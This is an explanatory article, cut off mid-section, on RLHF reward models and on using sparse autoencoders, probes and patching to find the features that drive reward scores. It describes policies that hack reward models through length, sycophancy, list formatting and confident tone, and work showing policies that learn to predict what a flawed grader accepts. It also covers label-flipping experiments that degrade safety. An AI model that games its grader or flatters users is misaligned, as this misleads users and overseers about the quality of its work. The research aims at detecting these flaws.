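# Sparse-autoencoder and probe studies of reward models that policies exploit

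## Reward models, the shortcuts policies learn, and two tools for reading activations

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons in which people or other AI systems picked the better of two answers. They then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has been a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant since OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT in 2022.

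A reward model's score is only a proxy for answer quality. A policy can raise the score by writing longer answers, agreeing with the user, adding bullet points or sounding confident, even if the answers are no better. Researchers can study this by comparing scores with answers. Some now decompose the reward model's activations to find what affects the score, and a few then look for a counterpart in the policy trained on that score.

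### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations, called the hidden state, for every token at every layer. It multiplies the last hidden state by a large matrix to get a value for each entry in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that matrix with a reward head, a single vector η of the same length as the hidden state h, so that the score is r = η·h. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, h has length 4,096 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the score for an essay is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers.

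The reward model's head can produce a value at every token, but only the last value is used as the reward. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists the values for every token of one machine-written summary. They start at −4.87 and −4.47, stay negative almost to the end, then rise to 0.24 at the second-to-last token and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker, so the summary's reward is 0.65.

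The training data hold choices and no scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1.2 raises the chance for the higher-reward answer to 1/(1 + 0.301), or about 77%. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.26 when the chosen answer leads by 1.2 and 1.46 when it trails by 1.2. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking became one comparison.

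The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change it, so a score of 0.65 means nothing until it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. A deeper problem is that choices do not reveal the labelers' reasons. If longer answers won more often because they contained more, a network that rewards content and a network that rewards length will fit the choices about equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not show which network you have. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not trained on with 69.6% accuracy.

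### Training against the score

The policy begins as a copy of a starting model, π₀, usually one that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason for not leaving it at that: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. So developers charge the policy for drifting. For a given prompt it maximizes

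E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy has not moved, and β sets the price per unit of movement.

This problem has an exact solution, and it takes two lines. Define π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve that for r(y), substitute it into the objective, and what remains is β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second costs nothing exactly when π = π*. The optimum is therefore

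π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

A small flaw in r can have a large effect on the policy. If the reward model adds 0.5 to any answer with bullet points, whatever else the answer contains, the predicted chance that a person prefers a bulleted answer to an otherwise equal one is only σ(0.5), or 62%. But at β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies the odds that an answer has bullet points by e⁵, or about 148. Bullet points would go from 1% of the starting model's answers to 60% of the optimal policy's, or from 5% to 89%.

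The KL penalty works as designed throughout. Going from 1% to 60% adds about 2.1 units of KL, which is a penalty of 0.21 at β = 0.1, but it raises the reward by 0.295.

Published work has used β values of 0.1 and lower. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 in one training method and started from 0.01 in another, and *RLBFF* (2025) settled on 0.01 after a search. At 0.01 the factor would be e⁵⁰, which effectively means "nearly every answer". Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. The formula also describes an endpoint that actual training runs approximate at best. The factor of 148 therefore indicates the direction and strength of the pressure but is not a forecast.

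Real cues do not come with a tidy constant of 0.5 attached. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one here, a common source of confusion.) If a share p of the starting model's answers carries the cue, the optimal policy changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the cue and m₀ the average among those without. So a cue that the starting model almost never produces hardly grows, unless the reward for it is enormous. The less obvious part concerns the averages. Exponentials give most of the weight to the very highest scores, and agreeable answers can therefore score lower than honest corrections on average and still gain ground, provided a few of them score extremely high. Nor does any of this require training. In best-of-N selection one samples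 N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and Shapira and colleagues show that a cue spreads there too when it is over-represented among the top scores.

### Reward hacking and four cues

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter definition from earlier work, in which true performance has to fall. The looser definition suits surface cues better, since padding an answer often doesn't make it worse. The score can come from a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a program such as a test suite, and "grader" covers all of them.

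Policies learn cues more readily than quality because cues are easier to produce. For instance, adding a list is easier than giving a correct answer. The drift penalty does little to prevent this, as Wang and colleagues point out, because KL sums changes in token probabilities regardless of what they mean, and an agreeable tone requires few such changes. Four cues recur throughout the research.

In a set of human votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. These gaps alone don't show that the judges favored length itself, since longer answers may contain more information. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature of an answer spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

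Reward models can favor answers that agree with the user, a bias usually called sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for it, using only questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest when the user gave no opinion. Adding a user's suggestion shifted the scores toward agreement. The shift was statistically significant in all five models, but much smaller in the four newer ones than in the older one.

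Reward models can give higher scores to answers that use formatting such as bold type, lists, emojis or links. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in whether they used a list, the model scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when they added list-favoring pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data.

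**Surface signs of correctness** include a confident tone, what looks like a worked derivation, and many steps. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer, gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. These signs are the hardest cue to isolate because correct answers tend to have them too.

Reducing one cue can also increase another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model at β = 0.02, subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens. Answers got shorter, as intended, but their wording also became more confident and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, which measuring length alone would not have shown. In the runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

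### Sparse autoencoders, probes and ablation

The 4,096 numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret individually, because a network typically spreads one idea over many of them and uses each for many ideas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the hidden state in more readable terms. It learns a dictionary with many more directions than the hidden state has numbers, and it has to rebuild each hidden state from only a few of those directions. For a token in the middle of a bulleted recipe, an SAE might represent the hidden state as 3.1 times a "bulleted list" direction, plus 1.4 times "cooking", plus 0.6 times "instructions", plus a small error, with every other entry at zero. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and 3.1 is the activation of the "bulleted list" feature on that token.

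In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder computes the activations f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder returns the reconstruction ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Training penalizes reconstruction error and a lack of sparsity in f.

The great advantage of an SAE is that it can find a cue no one thought to test, because researchers don't specify what it should look for. The drawback is that they have to label its features afterwards. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs for discovery, distinguishes a feature (a number inside a network) from a concept (a quality that a person recognizes in a text). For example, "bulleted list" is a concept that someone attached to a feature after reading the passages that activated it most, and that label may be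 wrong.

A linear probe works the other way round and starts from the label. Collect 2,000 answers to users who stated a false opinion, mark which answers agree, record the hidden state at the end of each, and fit one direction w so that w·h is high for the agreeing answers and low for the others. If w sorts new answers correctly, the hidden state contains the information in a simple form. The reward head is a close relative. Liu and colleagues note that with the hidden states held fixed, fitting the head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers, so one can think of it as a probe for "people chose this one". (In practice the rest of the network trains along with it. The head's linearity also lets one divide a score into a contribution from each feature.)

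Both tools find correlations. A reward model's hidden state may well encode that an answer agrees with the user without this affecting the score. Ablation tests for an effect by removing the direction w, scaled to length one, from the hidden state h. It replaces h with h − (w·h)w, and the model then computes the score from the changed state. If the scores of agreeing answers fall by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the score depended on that direction. If no score changes, the model did not use the information, at least along that direction.

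In practice, the features that register something in the input are often not the ones that affect the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled features from Google's Gemma 2 models and measured how well each one tracks particular input words and how strongly it pushes the model to write particular words when amplified. Few features did both. One feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. Another, in layer 22, did not detect hair in the input, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

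Ablation also cannot cleanly remove every bias. *One Bias After Another* describes agreement as a bias whose direction lies along the reward's own direction in activation space, so simple subtraction cannot remove the bias without also affecting the reward.

### What a match in the policy could mean

Suppose researchers find a feature for bulleted lists in a reward model, show by ablation that it raises the score, and then find a feature for bulleted lists in the policy. These findings could support any of three claims that differ a good deal in strength.

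The weakest is *shared detection*, in which both networks register the cue. We should expect roughly this even before any training on rewards, since the InstructGPT recipe makes the reward model and the policy from the same kind of fine-tuned language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on Gemma and Llama that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The paper traces this difference to the underlying pretrained models. A list feature that appears in both the reward model and the policy may likewise be inherited from a common origin, even when a crosscoder (an SAE trained on two networks at once) matches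 the two copies. The policy's starting model is the obvious control. If the feature is just as active there, the match has no bearing on what the policy learned from the reward.

*Strengthened production* is the claim that training on the reward strengthened a policy feature that causes the cue to appear in the output. Supporting this claim requires comparing the policy before and after training, and showing that answers lose their bullet points when the feature is ablated. Given Arad and colleagues' result, the feature that recognizes lists in a text is probably not the one that writes them. Comparison with a reward model is harder still, because a reward model has no vocabulary output and its features can only change a score, not promote words. A reward-model feature that detects lists therefore corresponds to a policy feature with a different function, and the two are not guaranteed to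 have similar directions.

The most ambitious claim, *grader representation*, is that the policy's activations represent what its grader rewards, as distinct from what the task calls for. Reward hacking does not require this, because the optimum above only reweights answers by their scores, and a policy could reach it by habit without representing the grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) offers evidence for the claim. It reports that policies training against a flawed grader learn to predict which answers the grader will accept, and that a probe for this ability forecasts later hacking while the visible rate is still low. When the researchers changed the grader, the ability moved to whichever flaw still earned reward, which a habit of writing bullet points would not be expected to do. Ablating the directions involved reduced the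 hacking.

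## How a reward score is divided among features

Because the reward head is linear and an SAE writes the hidden state as a sum, a reward score splits into one number per feature. Start from the score at the last token, r = η·h + b, where b is a constant that some reward heads add. Write fᵢ for the activation of feature i, dᵢ for its direction, c for the decoder's constant and e for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct:

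h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c + e.

Multiplying both sides by η and adding b gives

r = Σ (η·dᵢ)fᵢ + (η·c + b) + η·e.

Feature i therefore contributes (η·dᵢ)fᵢ. The factor η·dᵢ is the number of points of score per unit of activation, and it is the same for every text, so only the activation fᵢ depends on the answer. *IR³* (2026) uses the same breakdown under the name "reward scorecard".

The error term η·e can be large even when e is small compared with h. SAE training shortens e regardless of its direction, but e affects the score only through the part that lies along η. If h has length 100 and e has length 10, the squared length of e is only 1% that of h. Yet if η has length 0.1, the error can still move the score by up to one point. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found that errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations its SAEs reconstructed.

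### A worked example

Take an invented answer with three active features.

| Term | Activation | Score per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 3.0 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Answers the question | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Repetition | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | +0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **1.0** |

A competing answer in plain prose scores 0.4, which is 0.6 below the first answer, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first answer a σ(0.6), or 65%, chance of being preferred. Subtracting 3.0 times the formatting feature's direction from h removes that feature and lowers the first answer's score to −0.2. The gap becomes −0.6 and the chance falls to 35%, so without the contribution from its list formatting, the first answer scores below the plain-prose one.

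Subtracting the feature is slightly different from removing its whole direction from h, because dictionary directions overlap. If "answers the question" had an overlap of 0.2 with the list direction, removing the whole direction would take out a further 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 units. The score would then fall by 1.36 instead of 1.2, and the extra 0.16 would come from "answers the question".

Formatting and answering the question each contribute 1.2, and you can't tell from the arithmetic which of them should raise the score. If the user asked for a packing list, the list formatting is part of a good answer. A large contribution means that the feature moves the score on that text, not that the feature is illegitimate or that a policy will exploit it. Shapira and colleagues' result implies that exploitation also depends on how often the starting model writes lists and how high its best-scoring lists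 score.

### Before the last layer

The formula is exact only when h is the vector that the head multiplies. Llama-type models divide the hidden state by its overall size just before the head. If the SAE's input is the state before this division, removing one feature also rescales the contributions of the others. For example, if the removal shrinks the state by 10%, the remaining contributions grow by about 11%.

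Only the final token's last-layer hidden state enters the score, so a "list" feature in that layer has to mean something like "this answer contained a list". The features that respond to the bullet points are in earlier layers, on the bullet tokens. Their influence passes through attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which transform each token's vector separately. Both are nonlinear, so for an early feature, η·dᵢ captures only what would reach the head if every later layer left it unchanged.

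Activation patching measures the full effect by running the reward model on an answer, replacing a single activation with its value from another answer, recomputing all the later layers, and recording the change in score. Replacing the activation with zero is called ablation. Zero would be an arbitrary value for an ordinary neuron, but *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends it for SAE features because a feature is nonzero only when it adds information.

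However, every activation needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in that activation. For a feature in a reward model, the estimate is

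Δ̂ᵢ = (∂r/∂fᵢ)·(fᵢ′ − fᵢ),

where fᵢ′ is the replacement value. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the network give the estimate for every feature at once. When a feature is active on many tokens, one can add up its effects over the tokens, as Marks and colleagues do for ordinary text. At the last layer the gradient is simply η·dᵢ, and setting fᵢ′ to zero gives −(η·dᵢ)fᵢ, which is the contribution in the table with its sign reversed. The additive account is thus the special case in which attribution patching makes no error.

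Elsewhere, the gradient estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a list feature in an early layer raises the score by 0.5 per unit of activation up to an activation of 2, and has no further effect beyond that. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is also zero, but removing it would lower the score by 1 point.

Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient at several activations between the present value and the replacement. The gradient is 0.5 over two-thirds of the range from 0 to 3 and zero over the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the three units of activation gives the correct value of 1.0. With ten evenly spaced points, as Marks and colleagues use, the estimate is 1.05.

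Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which two effects nearly cancel. If a feature adds 1.00 to the score by one route and subtracts 0.90 by another, its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the negative route by 10%, the estimated effect falls to 0.01.

Both failures hide features that matter, which is worse for an audit than a false alarm. Researchers usually ablate the top candidates, so they would discover that a false alarm has no effect, but they never test a feature whose estimate is near zero.

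### How good the estimates are

The accuracy depends heavily on what one patches. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for a whole hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured a median error of about 5% for attention heads and 42% for whole hidden states in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. An earlier comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), found that the estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects.

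The estimates work well for single SAE features, which are small. Zhang and Wang compared estimates with actual patching for about 2,500 features in each of two GPT-2 Small layers and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996. Marks and colleagues also found good agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, except in the earliest layers, where attribution patching underestimated the effects and integrated gradients did much better. But these correlations depend mostly on the features with large effects, so they could stay high even if the estimates missed a few moderate ones. All of these tests also used language models predicting words, so they don't establish the same accuracy for a reward model's score.

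The effect of removing several features together is harder to predict. Many SAEs keep only the most active features at each token, so removing some in one layer can change which ones a later SAE selects. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that integrated gradients predicted this effect best when they recomputed the selection along the integration path.

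Some methods find the bad estimates with less computation than patching every component. Zhang and Wang use an extra backward pass to measure how sharply the gradient changes, and flag a component when that change is large relative to the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2, which suggests that a few exact runs can correct much of the error.

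### The reward-lens library

Most tools for interpreting language models end by multiplying a hidden state by the vocabulary matrix, which a reward model lacks. The open-source Python library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the reward head's weight vector η instead.

Its basic tool, the Reward Lens, multiplies the hidden state after each layer by η to trace where in the network the preferred answer begins to score higher. Component attribution multiplies each sublayer's output by η instead. Every attention and MLP sublayer adds its output to a running total, so the score splits over sublayers just as it does over features. The library can also swap a sublayer's output between two answers (activation patching) and train an SAE and rank its features by η·dᵢ. It can score small sets of paired answers that differ in a surface cue, and find directions for concepts such as agreement or hedging.

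A causal test with the concept tool adds little at the last layer, the tool's default. Adding any direction v there must change the score by η·v per unit, apart from the effect of normalization. Nadaf added six concept directions to the hidden state of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model, and found that the score changed linearly. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a direction, but any direction would give a linear response at the last layer. The reported slopes are consistent with this, since each is about 2.9 times the concept's alignment with η.

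The agreement direction had the steepest slope of the six. Yet on two test pairs, Skywork scored flattering agreement with a false claim well below an honest correction. Two pairs are very few, but they suggest that a positive contribution from "agreement" doesn't necessarily indicate sycophancy, since people also agree with true claims.

Nadaf validated the library on Skywork and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, using about 695 answer pairs per model from RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single η. The library uses the average of the 19 vectors instead, so the decomposition is approximate even at the last layer.

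In Skywork, the score gap between preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, at 64–78% depending on the category. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, component attribution ranked the last MLP among the ten largest contributors to the score in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models.

### When attribution and patching disagree

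Nadaf then ranked the 64 sublayers twice, by their direct contribution and by the effect of patching them, and measured the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
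| **Mean** | **−0.256** | **−0.027** |

The *reward-lens* page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes the correlations as "never positive". That is true of the means, but two of ArmoRM's three values are slightly positive. More importantly, each value comes from a single pair of answers, the first in its category. Patching all the sublayers takes about half an hour per pair, while attribution takes ten seconds, and Nadaf left the rest of the roughly 695 pairs out of this comparison.

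On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's largest direct contributions came from its last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. In patching, the first MLP had the largest effect, at 30.31, followed by the second at 11.53, while the late MLPs had effects near zero. Nadaf attributes this difference to redundancy, since parallel paths can make up for the loss of a late MLP but nothing downstream can recover from damage to an early layer.

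That can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP. Only normalization and the head come after it, so no later layer can compensate for a change in its output. Replacing that output at the final token should therefore change the score roughly in line with the MLP's contribution.

The way the library patches answers of different lengths may be responsible. It matches the two answers token by token from the start and copies only as many positions as the shorter one has. If the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activations. The last MLP's output at other tokens never reaches the head, so patching that MLP has no effect, however much it contributes to the score.

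In the first layers, the same procedure inserts the processing of one answer's words into the middle of the other answer's sentences. An effect of 30 points is almost five times the average gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers, so it looks more like the result of a garbled input than of a lost preference. Whether the length problem arose here depends on which answers in the three pairs were longer. Either way, the negative correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general.

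Nadaf's results are also not evidence against attribution patching. Nadaf compared patching with *direct* contributions, which leave out a component's effects through later layers. Attribution patching uses gradients, which include those effects. Nadaf did not decompose the score into SAE features for either model, and lists that as the next experiment.

Still, the two measures can disagree without either being wrong, which matters for any list of a reward model's "important" features. A bullet-point detector in layer 8 may have η·dᵢ = 0 and so be missing from a list sorted by direct contribution, even though ablating it would remove the 1.2 points that a last-layer list feature adds. A middle-layer feature can also point strongly along η but have no effect because later layers undo it. Sorting last-layer features by contribution shows which terms the head added up, but finding what produced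 those terms requires ablating earlier features.

Kramár and colleagues' procedure for language models would suit such lists well. They first patch the components with the highest estimates, one by one, to remove false positives. Then they patch random groups of the low-ranked components to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed.

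## What sparse autoencoders find in preference reward models

Nadaf left decomposing real scores into SAE features for future work, but others had already begun. Two years before *reward-lens*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) searched an open reward model, also called a preference model, for the features that moved its score (*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*). In another early attempt, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained SAEs on small Pythia language models to find what those models had learned about reward during RLHF. Later papers used SAE features to select training data, and then to build new reward models.

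### The GPT-J study

The reward model had 6.9 billion parameters and, according to the post, was based on GPT-J, an older open language model. It was trained on Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") conversations, in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH conversations. The SAE for layer 20 left much of the variance unexplained. Riggs suspected that a reward model's late hidden states may not be sparse sums of features. That would be a problem because a score divides most neatly among features in the late layers.

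Riggs and Brinkmann scored the roughly 160,000 pairs in HH and kept the 2,000 with the largest gap between the chosen and the rejected reply. On those pairs, they used attribution patching to pick 300 candidates from a layer's 32,000 features, then ablated the 300 one by one and recorded the actual change in score. Ablating every feature would have taken about a hundred times as much computation. Using only the most extreme pairs favors cues with large effects, and could easily miss a cue that adds a little to many scores, as length might.

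One feature responded to "I don't know". On one pair, removing the feature raised the chosen reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected reply's score unchanged, since the feature was inactive there. The increase of 1.23 is larger than the model's average gap of 1.04 between chosen and rejected replies. Riggs then wrote some answers by hand and scored them. "I don't know" scored −7.19 when it was the intended answer, lower than both the irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France and a "yo mama" joke.

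The model also penalized repetition and URLs. Several features responded to fragments of a URL, such as the "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com", and their directions overlapped a good deal. An answer with a made-up link scored lower than the same irrelevant fact about Paris.

Adding the polite phrases "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." clearly raised the score, and Riggs traced the effect to four features, one of which fired on "No problem" only when a "thank you" came before it. A reply saying that the user was right and the assistant wrong did even better, scoring much higher than the plain answer. This result held for questions about who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. The features involved responded to "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Many of the other features seemed desirable in a reward model, including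 some for staying on topic and for correct grammar.

Ablating features moved the scores in the expected direction nearly every time, but it often removed only part of the effect. Ablating the three capitulation features lowered the score, but not to the plain answer's level. With URLs, a penalty remained after the five strongest features were ablated. For "Thank you. No problem!", ablating the four features returned the score to its starting point when the answer read "The capital of France is Paris", but not when it read "France's capital is Paris".

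Part of the reason is that an SAE may split one cue among several features. After removing the main repetition feature, Riggs found another that fired on the punctuation following repeated text, and removing both helped more. The combined effect was largest for word-for-word repeats, small for paraphrases and absent for answers without repetition, as one would hope. Another part is that the hand-written answers also differed in whether they had a full stop, and the model gave higher scores to those that did. The reconstruction error may also carry some of the effect. Features found this way can show that a cue matters while accounting for only part of its effect.

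### Objections in the comments

One reader asked whether SAEs are needed to find these cues. Developers already read high-scoring answers, guess at a cue, add it to an answer and check whether the score rises, which is how they learned about length. Riggs replied that features help isolate the cue being tested. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length may also delete punctuation, and a list of active features would reveal that. The reply is reasonable, but Riggs had not compared the two methods. Some features also fired on film titles and the names of famous people, and Riggs could not turn them into edits that changed the score.

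Another reader found the features crude and wondered whether SAEs can only find crude features, or whether preference learning is "really just that dumb". Riggs blamed the model, because GPT-J is weak, HH is inconsistent, and the reward model did not separate chosen from rejected replies well. Riggs would have been very surprised to find the same flaws in the reward model behind ChatGPT.

Riggs added that the model had trained on only the last 136,000 of the 156,000 pairs, and that the average gap is 1.36 on those pairs, compared with 1.04 on the full set. These figures imply that on the 20,000 pairs it had not seen, the model scored the *rejected* reply higher by more than a point on average, so either one of the figures is wrong or the model generalized very badly.

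The most important objection for reward hacking is that the tests used hand-written answers, so they may show only that the model fails on strange text. A reader counted strings in the HH training data and found that the counts explained where the model got its rules of thumb, but that many training pairs went against them. The model might therefore weigh other properties as well when it scores realistic replies. Riggs thought the objection probably applied to the "thank you" result, since assistants in HH seem to answer a user's thanks but never to thank themselves.

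A policy drifts during training from the text its reward model learned from, so a flaw that appears only on unusual answers can still do harm. But by Shapira and colleagues' formula, even a large bonus would hardly spread answers about Paris in which the assistant thanks itself, because they are so rare. Assistants write "You're right" often, so a bonus for that phrase could have more effect.

### Ranking features by chosen and rejected answers

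Riggs and Brinkmann started from the reward model's score, whereas Shi, Xie and colleagues (*SAFER*, 2026) started from the training data and looked for features that are more active in one kind of answer than in the other. They trained reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features at three-quarters of the network's depth, first on web text and then on the last token of each sentence in the safety data.

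For each feature they added up its activation over all chosen answers (h⁺) and over all rejected answers (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. Suppose C is 100. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 gets s = 200/500 = 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but gets only 2/104, or about 0.02, so C keeps rare features from crowding the top of the list. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with a rating of 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

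They then scored each training pair by how much more the chosen answer activated "safe" features, and how much less it activated "unsafe" ones, than the rejected answer, adjusting for length. To test the ranking, they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, so that the unsafe answer counted as preferred, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. With no labels flipped, the model scored 92.30 on safety and 89.39 on chat.

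| How the flipped pairs were chosen | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.24 | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| Largest reward gap | 89.86 | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 92.30 | 91.89 | 76.82 |
| SAFER's features | 83.11 | 71.76 | 91.34 |

Flipping 0.5% of the data, about 510 pairs, lowered safety accuracy by nine points. Flipping 5% lowered it by over twenty points, while chat accuracy stayed high. The larger model's safety accuracy likewise fell from 94.86 to 75.14, while its chat accuracy stayed above 90.

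Removing the lowest-ranked pairs instead of flipping the highest had a much smaller effect. The best result came from removing 4% of the pairs, which raised safety accuracy from 92.30 to 94.20 in the small model and from 94.86 to 96.46 in the large one. Random removal gave between 91.22 and 92.97 in the small model, so the gain is not far outside the noise. The paper's tables are also inconsistent for the small model with 8% removed, listing 93.38 in one place and 92.86 in another.

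Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the text directly, which tests whether reading the answers would work as well as using SAFER's features. GPT-4o-mini was far worse at finding the pairs that teach safety, but it was a weak baseline. Flipping the pairs it picked lowered chat accuracy by more than twelve points and barely changed safety accuracy, so its scores seem to have tracked something other than safety. Several of SAFER's features respond to refusals, and a search for "I cannot" might have found many of the same pairs, but they did not try one.

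These results don't establish that the reward model uses these features to compute its score, because flipping the label on a pair where one answer refuses and the other explains credit card fraud will damage a reward model regardless of how the pair was found. The direct evidence is a small experiment on one feature, number 3389, which fires on refusals and on text discouraging violence. Multiplying its activation by five raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. This feature therefore affects the score, mainly on safety pairs, but the experiment didn't test the other 31 features.

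The labels may also be unreliable. Feature 1472 ranks first with s = 0.59, so it is more active in the *chosen* answers, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful and discriminatory material. Presumably it fires on answers that name a harm in order to refuse it. Feature 11702 is on the unsafe side of the list, but both GPT-4o and the human annotators described it as text about *avoiding* violence. In one of its example pairs, the user asks for tips on backstabbing in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected answer is a refusal to help.

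That pair points to a risk in cleaning data this way. In another pair, a user wants to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon. The chosen answer explains how and mentions the legal uncertainty, while the rejected answer refuses. This pair scores −3.94 on a feature for refusing illegal requests, which counts toward removing it. But reward models learn from pairs like this that a refusal can be the worse answer, and if enough of them are removed, refusing becomes a surface cue.

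### When the difference is mostly form

Ranking features by how much they differ between good and bad answers has a general weakness, which Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) encountered with reasoning problems in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. To find features for good reasoning, they took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a reinforcement-learning dataset and trained an SAE on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, as it read them.

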